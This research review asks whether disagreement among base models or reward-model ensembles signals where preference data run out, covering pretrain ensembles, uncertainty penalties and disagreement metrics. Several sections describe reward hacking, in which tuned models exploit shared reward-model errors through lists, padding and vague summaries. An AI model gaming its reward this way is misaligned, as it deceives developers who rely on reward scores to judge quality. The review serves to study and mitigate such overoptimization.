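Reward models trained from the two pretrained models score nearly the same on safety and following precise instructions, but differ by 7 points on maths and 17 on ties. The ties test uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks that a reward model scores all the correct answers above the wrong ones without strongly favouring one of them. So a large difference remained after training on 350,000 comparisons, and it was largest on questions with no single best answer. This only hints that base models matter most when preferences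 are weak, because the ties test has just 102 prompts and doesn't measure which correct answer a reward model favours, so two reward models could have equal scores while favouring different colours.

All of this concerns reward models, but Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) followed the tuned language models themselves in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (titled *Inside You Are Many Wolves* in the ICLR 2026 version). They gave the models short scenes. In one, someone has baked a cake, and a knowledgeable friend privately gives it two stars out of five. The language model then chooses what the friend would say from eight options, such as "good" or "not amazing". From many such choices, they estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative, to being kind, and to how the speaker comes across.

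In one study, researchers tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two preference datasets, using both DPO and PPO (a reinforcement-learning method that uses a reward model). The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Data emphasizing truthfulness raised the weight both models gave to being informative, and data emphasizing harmlessness raised the weight they gave to kindness. But across both datasets and both methods, Qwen still gave more weight than Llama to being informative, and Llama gave more to how the speaker comes across.

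There was one exception, in the estimated balance a speaker wants to project, which runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure informativeness. After PPO, it was about 0.7 for both models and both datasets. After DPO, it was close to 1 for Qwen and noticeably lower for Llama. In the PPO runs, a single reward model scored both language models' responses, which may have pushed them to the same balance, whereas under DPO each model learns its own implicit reward. Whether a difference survives can therefore depend on the tuning method as well as the data.

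### Fine-tuning before the preferences

Supervised fine-tuning can erase a disagreement before preference tuning starts. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and tracked their answers to 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Another language model classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. In the smallest Llama model, fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, quickly raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, left that probability almost unchanged and made supportive answers more likely. Both shifts were toward the dominant stance in the dataset used.

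Preference tuning on two popular datasets then changed these stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the pairs of preferred and rejected responses, which usually take similar stances and differ in length, tone or style, as in the flattery example. When they deliberately built pairs with different stances, DPO raised the probability of a supportive answer about immigration by 0.53, while PPO hardly changed it. Even with the ordinary data, though, one method raised the probability of a supportive answer about climate change by 0.27.

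If two base models disagree about immigration but both then learn to be neutral from WildChat, the tuned models will agree even though the preference data don't settle the question. Measuring disagreement after supervised fine-tuning would avoid this kind of misleading warning, but it would be less convenient than using the base models as released.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, found more persistence than this in cognitive biases. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds. They then measured 32 biases, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. The grouping was significant but loose. On a scale where 0 means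 no separation between groups and 1 means perfect separation, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. Grouping by pretraining was also stronger when they compared the models on thousands of individual scenarios, and in a separate set of Llama 2 and Mistral models.

But their measurements of the untrained starting points are a problem for the warning. Scores run from −1 to 1, and zero means no systematic bias.

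| Bias | OLMo before | OLMo after | T5 before | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring certain outcomes | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Believability, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Believability, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

On valid arguments, the two models' scores were 0.07 apart before instruction tuning and 0.82 apart afterwards. The later scores come from models tuned on their original instruction data, but when Itzhak and colleagues swapped the data, most OLMo versions still had negative scores and most T5 versions still had positive ones. Pretraining evidently left a difference that barely showed in the untuned models' answers. A developer who compared those answers would have seen agreement and had no warning. Perhaps the pretrained models scored near zero because they weren't really following the questions. If so, better prompting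 or a look at their probabilities might have revealed the difference.

The cleanest test of pretraining's effect would change only the pretraining text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) does roughly this with four versions of one model, pretrained on different amounts and kinds of text about AI. All four then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. Models pretrained on favourable accounts of AI behaviour remained better aligned than the baselines, even though about 26,000 of the preference pairs concerned safety and so bore on the behaviour in question.

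### The missing test, prompt by prompt

These results, mostly averages over many prompts, show that models with different pretraining often remain different after tuning. But the warning works only if the prompts where base models disagree most are also the ones where the tuned models disagree most. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured and compared both kinds of disagreement.

The study closest to this question is *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026). It sampled 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts at successive stages of training and measured how similar a model's responses to the same prompt were to each other. Prompts that drew the most uniform responses after supervised fine-tuning also did so after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99. Preference tuning therefore seems to preserve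 which prompts draw more varied answers from a model. But this is not evidence about disagreement between models, because two models can each answer uniformly and still give different answers. The comparison also starts after supervised fine-tuning, so it leaves out the base models.

In a smaller experiment in the same work, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When prompted afterwards for a metaphor about time, the model still used a river in 48% of its responses and did not learn the sandwich metaphor. Changing that took five to seven copies of the example, whereas a single example was enough to reinforce a metaphor the model already favoured.

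*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also works question by question. It scores how harmless a model's answers are before and after fine-tuning on a narrow topic, and tries to predict the later scores from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. This before-and-after comparison is the right kind, but the paper doesn't study preference tuning or measure disagreement between models.

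Some evidence suggests that sharing a base model does little to guarantee similar preferences after tuning. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Hermes 3 came from the same pretrained weights, but their preferences were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05). This is weak evidence, because one of the two gave usable answers to only 37% of the questions. Hung also asked in five different formats and found that most of the differences between models changed with the format.

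A direct test would give a few hundred prompts to several pretrained models, tune all the models on the same data, and compare how the prompts rank by disagreement before and after tuning. Some prompts would have to be close to the preference data and others far from it. Otherwise, a strong correlation might only mean that certain questions divide models regardless of the preference labels. Each base model would also need several tuning runs to show how much disagreement comes from the random seed. Hung's results suggest asking every question in more than one way.

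## Do reward models disagree more where the preference data run out?

Comparing reward models is a partial substitute for that test. Researchers can train dozens of them on the same comparisons, have them score the same responses, and check whether their scores differ more on responses unlike those in the data. The first such experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are small by current standards. They still matter because one varied the pretraining itself, which newer work has mostly not done.

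### One pretrained model

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimated that labeling 100,000 preference comparisons would take over four years of full-time work at five minutes each. They hoped to need fewer labels by using active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people label. A label should be more informative when the members of an ensemble disagree about the comparison than when they agree.

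In the active-learning experiment, all the reward models in an ensemble started from the same pretrained model, a 417-million-parameter version of DeepMind's Gopher. Each had its own randomly initialized final layer and was trained on a random half of the comparisons, with each comparison in that half counted twice. The algorithm drew 16 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, requested a label for the one on which the models' predictions varied most, and repeated this until it had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward models were not significantly more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Two other selection rules did no better, and the result was the same on news summaries, which the models had not seen in training.

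The selection rule or the dataset might have been at fault, so Gleave and Irving also tested whether disagreement tracked error. They trained a reward model on all the human labels and used it as an oracle to generate new labels with known probabilities. They then trained other ensembles on some of those labels and calculated how far each prediction was from the truth. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and 0.36 at best, with 42 members, so even the best ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13% of the variance in error. That ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated, in that predictions given a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time.

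Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they shared a pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to what the model learned in pretraining, which leaves the members little room to differ. They suggested that several smaller pretrained models might give better estimates of uncertainty than one large one. They also acknowledged other possible explanations. Random selection may be hard to beat on a task as narrow as judging summaries, and an algorithm that can only choose from existing pairs has less to gain than one that can ask for new ones.

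### Five pretrainings of the same model

Eisenstein and colleagues tested this suspicion in 2023. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five pretrained copies of Google's T5. The sizes were 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five copies of each size differed only in their pretraining seed, which determined the starting weights and, because no copy was trained on the whole corpus, the sample of web text used. Two of the tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between replies from an assistant. The third used labels for single examples to train models to judge whether a news article supports its summary.

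On held-out examples from the training domain, the reward models were almost equally accurate. At 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4% on summaries, 69.2% on assistant replies and 91.3% on news, with standard deviations below one point. Similar accuracy doesn't prove that they agreed, because two models that are each wrong on 28.6% of the summary comparisons could give different answers on as many as 57% of them.

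The researchers then had each reward model pick the best of 64 summaries that a language model had written for the same post, and counted how often two reward models picked the same one. Random picks would match 1.6% of the time.

| Reward model size | Same pretraining, different tuning seed | Different pretraining seed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 58.9% | 30.3% | 28.6 points |
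| 770 million | 54.6% | 26.0% | 28.6 points |
| 3 billion | 43.3% | 26.2% | 17.1 points |

This supports Gleave and Irving's conjecture, because changing the pretraining seed made the picks differ far more often than changing the tuning seed alone. However, the difference was smaller at 3 billion parameters, where changing only the tuning seed changed more than half of the picks. The gap on assistant replies also narrowed with model size, from 23 points to 12. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with much larger models. If the gap kept narrowing, a finetune ensemble would reveal most of what a pretrain ensemble does, with far less compute.

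Scores are more informative than counts of matched picks, which exaggerate the disagreement because two nearly equal summaries can easily swap ranks. At 3 billion parameters, the average summary scored 0.67, and the best of 64 scored 2.88 under the reward model that picked it. That summary scored 2.63 under reward models with the same pretraining and 2.35 under those with different pretraining. The apparent improvement was therefore about 89% as large when the pretraining was the same and 76% as large when it differed.

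The 76% is almost the same whether the reward model chooses from 2 summaries or from 64, and in the other comparisons of this kind the share falls by less than four points. If choosing from a larger set led to responses that the preference data didn't cover, the share should drop considerably. A constant share would result if the two models' scores simply had a correlation of about 0.76 on ordinary summaries. The best-of-64 test therefore shows that the reward models disagree a good deal and that pretraining adds to the disagreement, but it gives little evidence that they disagree more as the data run out.

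Reinforcement learning gives better evidence. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model against one of the summary reward models, sampled five summaries per post every 2,000 steps, and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked the five. The rank correlation fell as training went on. It fell most when the KL penalty was weak, which lets the language model move furthest from its starting point. The correlation was also lower for pairs with different pretraining. But part of the fall may be because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's responses more alike, and similar summaries are harder to rank consistently.

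The prompts in this experiment were all the same kind of Reddit post that the labellers had seen, and only the responses became unfamiliar. A warning based on disagreement among base models is supposed to work for unfamiliar prompts, such as a question about a family quarrel after training on cooking questions, but the experiment didn't include any.

### Disagreement as a penalty

If reward models disagree about responses that one of them overrates, a developer can use the disagreement to discourage those responses. The models' raw scores must first be comparable, because preference labels fix only the differences between scores, and two models can predict the same preferences with scores several points apart. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

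Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn the scores R₁, …, R_k from k reward models into one reward:

- mean: (R₁ + … + R_k) / k
- worst case: the lowest of the k scores
- uncertainty-weighted: mean − λ · variance of the k scores

The table applies them to three invented responses, with five reward models and λ = 0.5, a value that worked well in their experiments.

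| Response | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Off-topic answer that one model catches | 3, 3, 3, 3, 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.68 |
| Padded answer that every model likes | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.00 |

The mean ranks the off-topic answer above the sound one, while the other two rules rank the sound answer higher. All three rank the padded answer first, because the reward models have no disagreement about it to penalise.

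The rules are more closely related than they look. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one expression,

effective reward = −β · log(average of exp(−R/β)),

in which the average runs over the plausible rewards and β is the strength of the KL penalty. As β grows, the expression approaches the mean, and as β shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so λ = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1. For the off-topic answer, the full expression gives 1.43 at β = 1 and only 0.16 at β = 0.1. At that common setting of β, a single dissenting reward model comes close to vetoing a response.

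Coste and colleagues tested the rules on ensembles of five reward models. The members of each ensemble started from the same small pretrained model in the open Pythia family and differed only in their tuning seeds. A larger reward model stood in for human judges, labelling the training comparisons and scoring the final responses. The researchers treated its score as the true one, so they could tell when the ensemble's score kept rising while the true score fell. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among real annotators.

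They then selected the best of up to 12,500 responses. The true score never started to fall with either the worst case or the variance penalty, but it did with the mean when labels were noisy. The ensembles improved the final score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Under PPO, both conservative rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent the decline entirely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

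These runs also show that even reward models with identical pretraining disagree more as a language model moves away from the labelled responses. During PPO on the mean reward, the variance among the five members' scores almost tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times with noisy labels. Adding the variance penalty to the reward limited the growth with noisy labels to about 20%. The difficulty of ranking similar responses can't explain the growth, because the variance compares scores for the same response.

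But flipping a quarter of the labels also made the variance much higher from the start. The prompts and the number of labels were the same, so the higher variance came from less reliable labels, not from gaps in coverage. Any threshold for "high" disagreement would have to account for the noise in the particular dataset.

Disagreement was very useful here but uninformative for Gleave and Irving, even though the members of each ensemble shared a pretrained model in both studies. Gleave and Irving wanted to use disagreement to rank ordinary comparisons by error, while the penalty only has to catch responses on which one reward model is badly wrong. The simulated judge was probably also easier to imitate than real people.

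Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and found smaller benefits. The table gives win rates for their 3-billion-parameter reward models, each choosing from 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies. A chosen response wins if a larger T5 reward model scores it above an unselected response from the language model.

| Rule | Summaries, pretrain ensemble | Summaries, finetune ensemble | Assistant, pretrain ensemble | Assistant, finetune ensemble |
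|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% | 79.7% | 78.8% |
| Median | 88.9% | 86.7% | 79.8% | 79.0% |
| Worst case | 88.3% | 86.8% | 79.2% | 78.8% |

Single reward models averaged 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on assistant replies. Ensembles of several reward models did better, and ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs (pretrain ensembles) did slightly better still. The larger T5 model had learned from the same preference data and might share the smaller models' mistakes, so the researchers also used PaLM 2, a separate language model, as a judge. Its judgments confirmed the advantage of pretrain ensembles on summaries but showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble on assistant replies.

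In this table, penalising disagreement never beats the plain mean. With smaller reward models, the penalty sometimes helped slightly on summaries. The largest gain was for the pretrain ensemble at 220 million parameters, whose win rate rose from 72.1% to 73.1%. If disagreement reliably marked overrated responses, subtracting it should help more than that. The result is not decisive, because a full standard deviation may be too strong a penalty and also lowers the scores of good responses on which the models disagree. Still, most of the ensemble's benefit came from averaging.

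Both kinds of ensemble have limits in reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues trained summarization models against 220-million-parameter reward models, using the mean reward for each ensemble. When they reduced the weight of the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01, the larger T5 model's score for the resulting summaries fell from −0.46 to −1.78 with a single reward model, from −0.46 to −1.31 with a finetune ensemble, and from −0.34 to −0.82 with a pretrain ensemble. With 770-million-parameter reward models, the same reduction again lowered the score with a single model and with a finetune ensemble, but raised it from 1.85 to 2.04 with a pretrain ensemble.

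### Mistakes that every member approves

Eisenstein and colleagues read the responses after reinforcement learning and found patterns that none of their ensembles had prevented. For example, assistant replies were more often formatted as lists. Only about 8% of the replies in the preference data were lists, and lists were no more common among the preferred replies than among the rejected ones. After training against the pretrain ensemble, about 50% of replies were lists, and the same happened with three of the five members when used alone.

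Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the post. In the preference data, preferred summaries were only slightly longer and copied only slightly more than rejected ones, but reinforcement learning increased both length and copying far beyond anything in the data. When news summaries were rewarded for factual accuracy, they instead became short and vague and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with few specific claims is rarely wrong.

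All the reward models in the ensemble scored these changes as improvements, so a penalty on disagreement could not discourage them. The models agreed even though the lists and long summaries, like the padded answer in the invented example, were unlike the labelled responses. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolated in the same wrong direction on responses far from the data.

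A 2026 analysis explains what disagreement can and can't detect. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, treat each reward model's score as the response's true quality plus an error. Suppose that there are J reward models, that each one's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two have an average correlation of ρ. Then, once any constant differences between the models' scores are removed,

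variance of the mean's error = σ² · (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

expected disagreement = σ² · (J − 1)(1 − ρ) / J

The error variance of the ensemble mean and the disagreement among the models add up to σ². With five reward models and σ² = 1, a correlation of 0.2 gives an error variance of 0.36 and a disagreement of 0.64. If the correlation is 0.8, the error variance rises to 0.84 and the disagreement drops to 0.16, so the ensemble looks more certain even though it is less accurate.

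If the errors get larger while their correlation stays the same, disagreement rises too, and the warning works. Whether reward models disagree more where the preference data run out therefore depends on how the size and correlation of their errors change there. The growing variance that Coste and colleagues found suggests that errors get larger, but the lists and long summaries suggest that some errors also become more alike.

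Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't show which of these has happened. If a padded answer were really one point better than people think, and every reward model's error on it were one point smaller, all the scores would stay the same, and so would the disagreement. Only outside evidence, such as new human labels, can distinguish the two possibilities.

In their own experiments, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The experiments measured errors against another reward model. Noise in that model looks like an error that all four share, so the true number may be somewhat higher. They also compared six ways of combining five reward models to choose among 32 answers to school maths problems. None reliably chose better answers than the plain mean, not even rules with learned weights, but the language model solved so few problems that small differences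 would have been hard to see.

### Making the members differ on purpose

When a developer already suspects a particular mistake, it is possible to build an ensemble that disagrees about it. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, start from a family of reward models that are all plausible given the preference data. They train the language model to do as well as possible under whichever member of the family is least favourable to it:

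maximise over π: the lowest value, across the family, of (average reward of π − average reward of π₀) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The least favourable reward model here is the one that gives the tuned model the smallest average improvement over its starting point π₀. Coste and colleagues' worst case instead takes the lowest score separately for each response.

Suppose the family contains one reward model that rewards flattery and another that penalises it equally, and that they agree about everything else. Any change in how much the language model flatters would then lower its score under one of the two, so the best it can do is flatter exactly as often as π₀ did. This kind of pessimism prevents an accidental reward from settling an open question, but the behaviour still comes from the starting model. Two developers who start from different base models would still end up with different amounts of flattery.

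If the family of reward models is too small, it may not include any close to what people actually want. If it is too large, some member will score almost any change as worse, and the language model will barely move from π₀. A varied set of base models could cause the same problem, because reward models built on them might disagree even about things that the preference data settle.

Fisch and colleagues tested their method on length, one of the weaknesses that pretrain ensembles had failed to catch. They used a reward model trained on human preferences to label pairs of summaries, then selected training sets in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time. They then trained five reward models on subsets in which that percentage differed, so some favoured long summaries more than others. All five started from the same PaLM 2 model.

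When longer summaries won at most half of the comparisons, the family clearly outperformed DPO and generally outperformed methods with a single reward model. The language model often ended up closest to a reward model whose length bias was the opposite of the training set's. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, a single reward model did better than the family. An ensemble of checkpoints from one training run, which were not designed to differ in any particular way, gave no improvement.

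Five reward models with the same pretraining handled a length bias, while five separately pretrained ones all rewarded summaries that were twice as long. The tests were not the same, but the results suggest that the way models differ can matter more than how much they differ. However, choosing how they should differ requires knowing about the bias in advance, and the appeal of using several base models is that they might reveal gaps nobody has thought of.

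### What newer studies add

The most impressive result for disagreement since 2025 addresses Gleave and Irving's problem. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) fitted 100 small reward heads to a single 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Following the randomised priors of Osband and colleagues, each head adds a trainable network to a fixed random one, which keeps the heads different where there are few labels. For every prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, and the algorithm requests a comparison of the pair whose ranking the heads disagree about most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched conventional training on 200,000.

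Disagreement can evidently be useful without varied pretraining. Asghari and colleagues used an ensemble with many more members than most of Gleave and Irving's, and chose among fresh responses instead of an existing pool. Disagreement accounts for only part of the tenfold saving, because their method also updates the reward model and the language model continuously as labels arrive, which alone did much better than conventional training. The labels came from another reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, not from people.

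In one example, Asghari and colleagues compared the heads' preferences between answers before training them on any labels. For a question about the sentiment of a sentence, the heads agreed most about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and disagreed most about "positive" and "Neutral." Their disagreement, like that between base models, couldn't reflect what the labels covered. But the pair they disagreed about most differs in meaning, so it is a sensible one to ask about first. Disagreement between base models might likewise help a developer decide which prompts to label, but Asghari and colleagues choose only which responses to compare and leave choosing the prompts to future work.

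The broadest comparison of methods is *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich. It covers ensembles of small heads, ensembles of lightweight adapters that modify every layer, random dropout of parts of the network, and a Bayesian calculation for the final layer. Each method gives a range for the reward of a response, and a prediction of which of two responses is better counts as confident if their ranges don't overlap. The main score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones.

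No method was best throughout, and the choice of method mattered less than the starting model. Methods that train only a head did much better from a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs than from an ordinary Qwen 3 model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The members of every ensemble in the comparison share a starting model. If that model is a finished reward model, they presumably share its mistakes too, so the recommendation to start from one may improve the average score while making common errors harder to see. The main results are averages over a benchmark and don't show whether the ranges widen on prompts far from the training data.

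Other recent methods also rely on a single pretrained model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* gets its ten reward models by training different heads on one frozen Gemma model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains one reward model, rather than an ensemble, to predict several quantiles of the reward, and treats a wide interval between them as a sign of uncertainty. The intervals come with a guarantee about how often they contain the true value, but such guarantees normally assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases, and this assumption is in doubt for an underdetermined prompt.

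*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) measures uncertainty with three reward models, all based on Qwen3-1.7B and trained on different resamples of the data. It reports that cautious training on a fixed dataset can increase reward hacking later, when the language model keeps learning from its own responses.

Some studies do vary the pretraining, but they measure accuracy rather than disagreement. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compares 40 language models as starting points and finds that replacing a Llama 3 model with the best alternative of similar size improves performance by 3% to 14%. *BaseReward* (2025) combines reward models for text and images built on two different bases. Adding a third, built on Qwen 3, raised accuracy on text from 80.7% to 82.7%. The third model was trained only on text, so the gain may come from specialisation as much as from different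 pretraining.

A developer who wants reward models with varied pretraining can't rely on picking the best ones from a leaderboard. In December 2024, more than half of the top 30 models on RewardBench, a widely used leaderboard, were based on Llama 3. Mixing families also adds disagreement that has little to do with missing data. Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to favour responses from their own base model, so a Llama reward model and a Qwen one may score a response differently just because its style is closer to one base model's than the other's.

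Most of the models needed for a better test already exist. Someone could train a reward model from each of the 40 starting points on the same preferences, then compare how much their scores differ on prompts close to the training data and far from it. New human labels on both sets of prompts would show whether the reward models make more errors where their scores differ more. Eisenstein and colleagues have released their 15 pretrained T5 models, which would allow the same comparison with only the pretraining seed changed.

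## How is disagreement between language models measured, and does it predict mistakes?

Comparing base models requires a measure of how much their responses to a prompt differ, and the choice of measure affects which prompts the models seem to disagree on most. Most of the evidence on whether these measures are useful comes from factual questions, because researchers can check whether models disagree more when one of them is wrong.

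### Probabilities over a shared list of answers

Suppose again that one base model advises "apologise first" 80% of the time and "give it time" 20% of the time, while another has the proportions reversed. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares them using entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Entropy is 0 bits when one answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. The divergence is the entropy of the models' average distribution, or mixture, minus the average of their separate entropies:

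JSD = H(average of p₁, …, p_S) − average of H(p₁), …, H(p_S), where H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p

The mixture of these two models is an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each model alone has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the divergence is 0.28 bits.

| First model | Second model | Entropy of mixture | Mean entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–20 | 20–80 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 80–20 | 60–40 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
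| 50–50 | 50–50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 100–0 | 0–100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Subtracting the mean entropy removes the variety within each model's own responses, so two models that are both evenly split between the same responses have a divergence of zero. Like the mixture-weighted log-ratio, the divergence gives almost no weight to responses that neither model would produce, but its terms are never negative, so they can't cancel.

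The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) says that Malinin and Gales used this quantity, which they called mutual information, to measure epistemic uncertainty in an ensemble. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out that the mean entropy can include ignorance that all the models share, so a divergence of zero doesn't mean they know the answer. They also multiply the divergence by S/(S − 1), where S is the number of models, because small groups otherwise seem to disagree less than large ones.

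If the developer has only sampled answers, not probabilities, chance alone creates some divergence. With ten samples each, two identical models that choose evenly among five answers would show an average divergence of 0.18 bits, or 0.04 bits if there were only two possible answers.

Long responses cause a different problem, because small differences in style add up. If each of 100 tokens is 5% more likely under the model that wrote the response than under the other model, the whole response is about 130 times as likely. The divergence then comes close to its maximum of 1 bit, even if both models give the same advice.

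### Comparing what responses mean

A common remedy is to sample several responses from each model and compare their meanings. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn each response into a vector of numbers that represents its meaning, and score the similarity of two responses by the angle between their vectors. From these similarities they calculate three quantities for a model:

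- self-inconsistency: 1 − the average similarity among the model's own responses
- total uncertainty: 1 − the average similarity between its responses and other models' responses
- disagreement: total uncertainty − self-inconsistency

Disagreement is therefore the similarity within a model minus the similarity across models. For the two advisers, let similarity be 1 if two responses give the same advice and 0 if they don't. Two responses from the first model match 68% of the time, and responses from different models match 32% of the time. Self-inconsistency is then 1 − 0.68 = 0.32, total uncertainty is 1 − 0.32 = 0.68, and disagreement is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36.

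The disagreement score depends on which model it is calculated for. If one model outputs "apologise first" 60% of the time and the other always does, the score is −0.08 for the first model and 0.40 for the second. A one-sided score suits Hamidieh and colleagues because they want to know whether to trust one particular model. For comparing several base models, it would be better to average the two directions, which gives 0.16 here and can't go below zero with this kind of similarity.

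The formula also compares each response with itself, which counts as perfect similarity. These self-comparisons make up a tenth of the comparisons within a model when there are ten responses per model, but half when there are two, which makes ordinary variety look like disagreement between models. Leaving out the self-comparisons solves the problem.

Sentences that give opposite advice may have similar vectors if they share a topic and most of their words, as "You should step in" and "You should not step in" do. A model trained to detect whether one sentence implies another is more likely to distinguish them. When Hamidieh and colleagues used such a model instead on trivia questions, total uncertainty identified wrong answers a little better for all five of their language models.

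### One model's surprise at another's answer

A third approach needs only one answer. In an example from Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Llama 3 8B says that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5 7B then reads the question and this answer, without writing anything itself, and gives the token "1942" a low probability. Cross-model perplexity summarises the second model's surprise over the T tokens of the answer:

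CMP = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(token, given the prompt and the answer so far))

If the second model gives the first model's two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, their geometric mean is 0.1 and the perplexity is the inverse, 10. Cross-model entropy is computed from the same pass over the text, but it measures how spread out the second model's probabilities are at each position, regardless of which token the first model chose. If the first model wrote "1942" and the second puts nearly all its probability on "1941", perplexity is high and entropy is low. If the second model spreads its probability over many years, both are high.

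High perplexity doesn't always mean disagreement. If the second model has a perplexity of 50 on the first model's one-token answer, it may favor a different answer, or it may choose evenly among 50 good answers. To tell these cases apart, one can sample many responses from the first model and subtract the second model's log probability for each response from the first model's. The average difference estimates the KL divergence between the two models, which is close to zero when both choose evenly among the same 50 answers.

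### Extra difficulties with base models

Model families split text into tokens in different ways, so their next-token predictions can't be compared directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared these predictions only between models whose vocabularies they could align, and reported prediction losses per byte of text. Comparing perplexity per token across families is misleading. If two models both give an answer a probability of 1 in 400, but one splits it into two tokens and the other into three, their perplexities are 20 and 7.4. Comparing the probability of the whole answer avoids this problem.

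A base model may also continue a question instead of answering it. Given the question about the quarrel between mother and sister, one model might write a reply, while another adds three more paragraphs from the same worried poster. The texts differ greatly, but this reflects the kind of web page each model predicts. Putting a few sample questions and answers before the prompt usually helps, though the samples can influence the advice. The developer could instead end the prompt partway through a sentence, such as "The first thing to do is", or compare only the probabilities of a fixed list of answers. The list has to cover most of what the models would write. If "apologise first" and "give it time" together have 1% of a model's probability, rescaling them to 100% bases the comparison on answers the model would rarely give.

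Question format can also cause disagreement. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) examines whether language models fail groups of questions together because they lack the same knowledge, and traces some of the pattern to shared random seeds, shared prompts and a preference for particular answer letters. If one base model favours option A and another favours option B, they will disagree on multiple-choice questions whatever the subject. Averaging results over different option orders removes this effect.

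The effect of wording is harder to average away, so a developer needs a noise floor, meaning the amount of divergence that rephrasing alone produces. The developer can estimate it by writing several paraphrases of each prompt and measuring how much each model's answers change between paraphrases. Disagreement between models counts only if it is clearly larger than this floor. Suppose a base model splits its answers 80–20 for one wording and 60–40 for another, a divergence of 0.03 bits. A divergence of 0.28 bits between models would stand out, but 0.04 would not. The floor should be estimated with the same number of samples as the main comparison, so that it includes the divergence due to chance.

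If every model changes its advice when a prompt is reworded, tuned models may do the same. These prompts belong in a separate group for someone to review, because a high noise floor doesn't show that the preference data determine how to answer them.

### Disagreement and prediction errors in base models

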